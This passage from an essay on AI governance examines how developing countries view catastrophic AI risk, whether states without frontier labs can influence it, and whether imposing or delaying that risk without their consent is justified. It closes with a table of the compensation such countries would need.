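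The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) likewise treats AI mainly as a means of development. It calls for investment in data, computing power and skills, and for protection against harms such as bias and job losses. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In Havana in 2023, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, declared that it opposed technological monopolies. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

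Some of these governments have also acknowledged the danger. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. Poorer countries can bring up catastrophic risk in both, but neither can stop an American or Chinese company from training a model.

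A government that asks for access to AI may want it to spread faster from Seattle to Lilongwe without wanting it to reach Seattle any sooner. A shorter wait raises a country's cutoff, so a government that secured better access might become more willing to accept risk. But none of these documents states how much risk its signatories would accept.

### Can countries without frontier labs influence the risk?

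Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence over catastrophic AI risk than most researchers assume. The technical part of their case is that a country can regulate the supercomputers and data centres on its territory, the workers whose ratings of AI answers developers use to train models, and the local programmers who adapt open-weight models.

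The technical argument is strongest for open-weight models. A programmer in any country can remove the safeguards from one, so a rule that applies only in the United States and China would not cover everyone able to do so. The argument is weaker for computing power. Abungu and colleagues point out that India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them among the world's 500 most powerful. But nearly all of the most advanced capacity is in the United States and China, so a company refused permission in India could train its model elsewhere.

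The rest of their case concerns international rules, which poorer countries have shaped before. Many argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hinder their growth, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for industrialised countries. They also argued that public health should come before patents, and in 2001 World Trade Organization members affirmed that governments could override drug patents to protect health.

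Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these governments came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. The governments might then resist safety rules, as many of them resisted limits on emissions. Rich countries could make this less likely by offering access to AI in exchange for support for the rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side, so a promise about AI would need to be easier to enforce.

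### The objection from consent

Even if AI were a good gamble for every country, no country would be entitled to take it on behalf of the others. A government that runs a 10% risk of killing everyone in Malawi without asking anyone there treats Malawians' lives as its own to gamble with.

People in poorer countries may also have good reasons to refuse a bet that a planner would take for them. They may not trust whoever is in charge of it. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trusted China. They may doubt that the benefits will reach them, which would be reasonable in sub-Saharan Africa, where people waited years for HIV drugs. Or they may care more about their children's survival than about being four times richer.

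A related argument from international law doesn't depend on consent. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. A state could meet this duty by making AI much safer without consulting people in other countries.

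Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that protecting life includes addressing hunger and diseases such as malaria, so a government could also cite the right to life as a reason to develop AI sooner.

### Delay without consent

The main reply is that people don't consent to delay either. If the United States or China holds back an AI that could cure tuberculosis, patients in Lilongwe will die during a delay they never agreed to. A pause can also do other harm. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, which would make progress more abrupt when it ended.

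One answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. The patient in Lilongwe has a strong claim not to be killed by an American AI system, but a weaker claim to have Americans invent a cure. This distinction helps justify a company's own decision to wait, but it does less to justify a government forbidding a company to supply a medicine that patients want, because the government is then preventing a rescue.

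Medicine usually handles such conflicts by letting each patient decide. A dying woman can try an unproven drug because the danger is hers alone. That isn't possible with AI, because she cannot accept the risk of extinction without imposing it on her neighbours, and if they insist on waiting, she has to wait too. If both launching and waiting required everyone's agreement, neither would be permissible, so consent cannot mean a veto for every individual.

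The reply does not show that the two choices are equal, because people can still decide to launch after a year's delay, but nobody can reverse an extinction. That is a good reason to wait while the world is deciding, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because people who die during the delay permanently lose their chance. The reply also doesn't give the developer country any special right to decide. If both choices affect everyone, people in Malawi should have a say in both.

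Requiring every country's agreement would also change the answer, because the lowest national cutoff would then apply instead of the average used by a planner who adds up welfare. A single country that expected to lose its exports could therefore block even perfectly safe AI unless someone compensated it.

The three-group example gives an idea of what fair compensation might cost. Suppose AI quadruples consumption in the developer country, and foreigners get only a yearly payment that starts immediately. The table shows the smallest payment that would leave each foreign group no worse off in expectation.

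| Risk of extinction | Payment per person, middle group | Payment per person, poor group | Share of the developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,450 | $130 | 21% |
| 10% | $3,470 | $290 | 51% |
| 15% | $6,380 | $500 | 95% |

At a risk of 5%, the country developing AI could compensate everyone with about a fifth of its gain. Above about 11%, the compensation would exceed its gain, although its citizens would accept a risk of up to 18.8% if they ignored everyone else. The payments would be smaller if AI's benefits also reached foreigners in other ways.

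Compensation makes it more reasonable for people to agree to the trade, but it cannot replace their consent. Some people would refuse at any price, and a government that accepted the money might not pass it on to the people whose lives were at stake.
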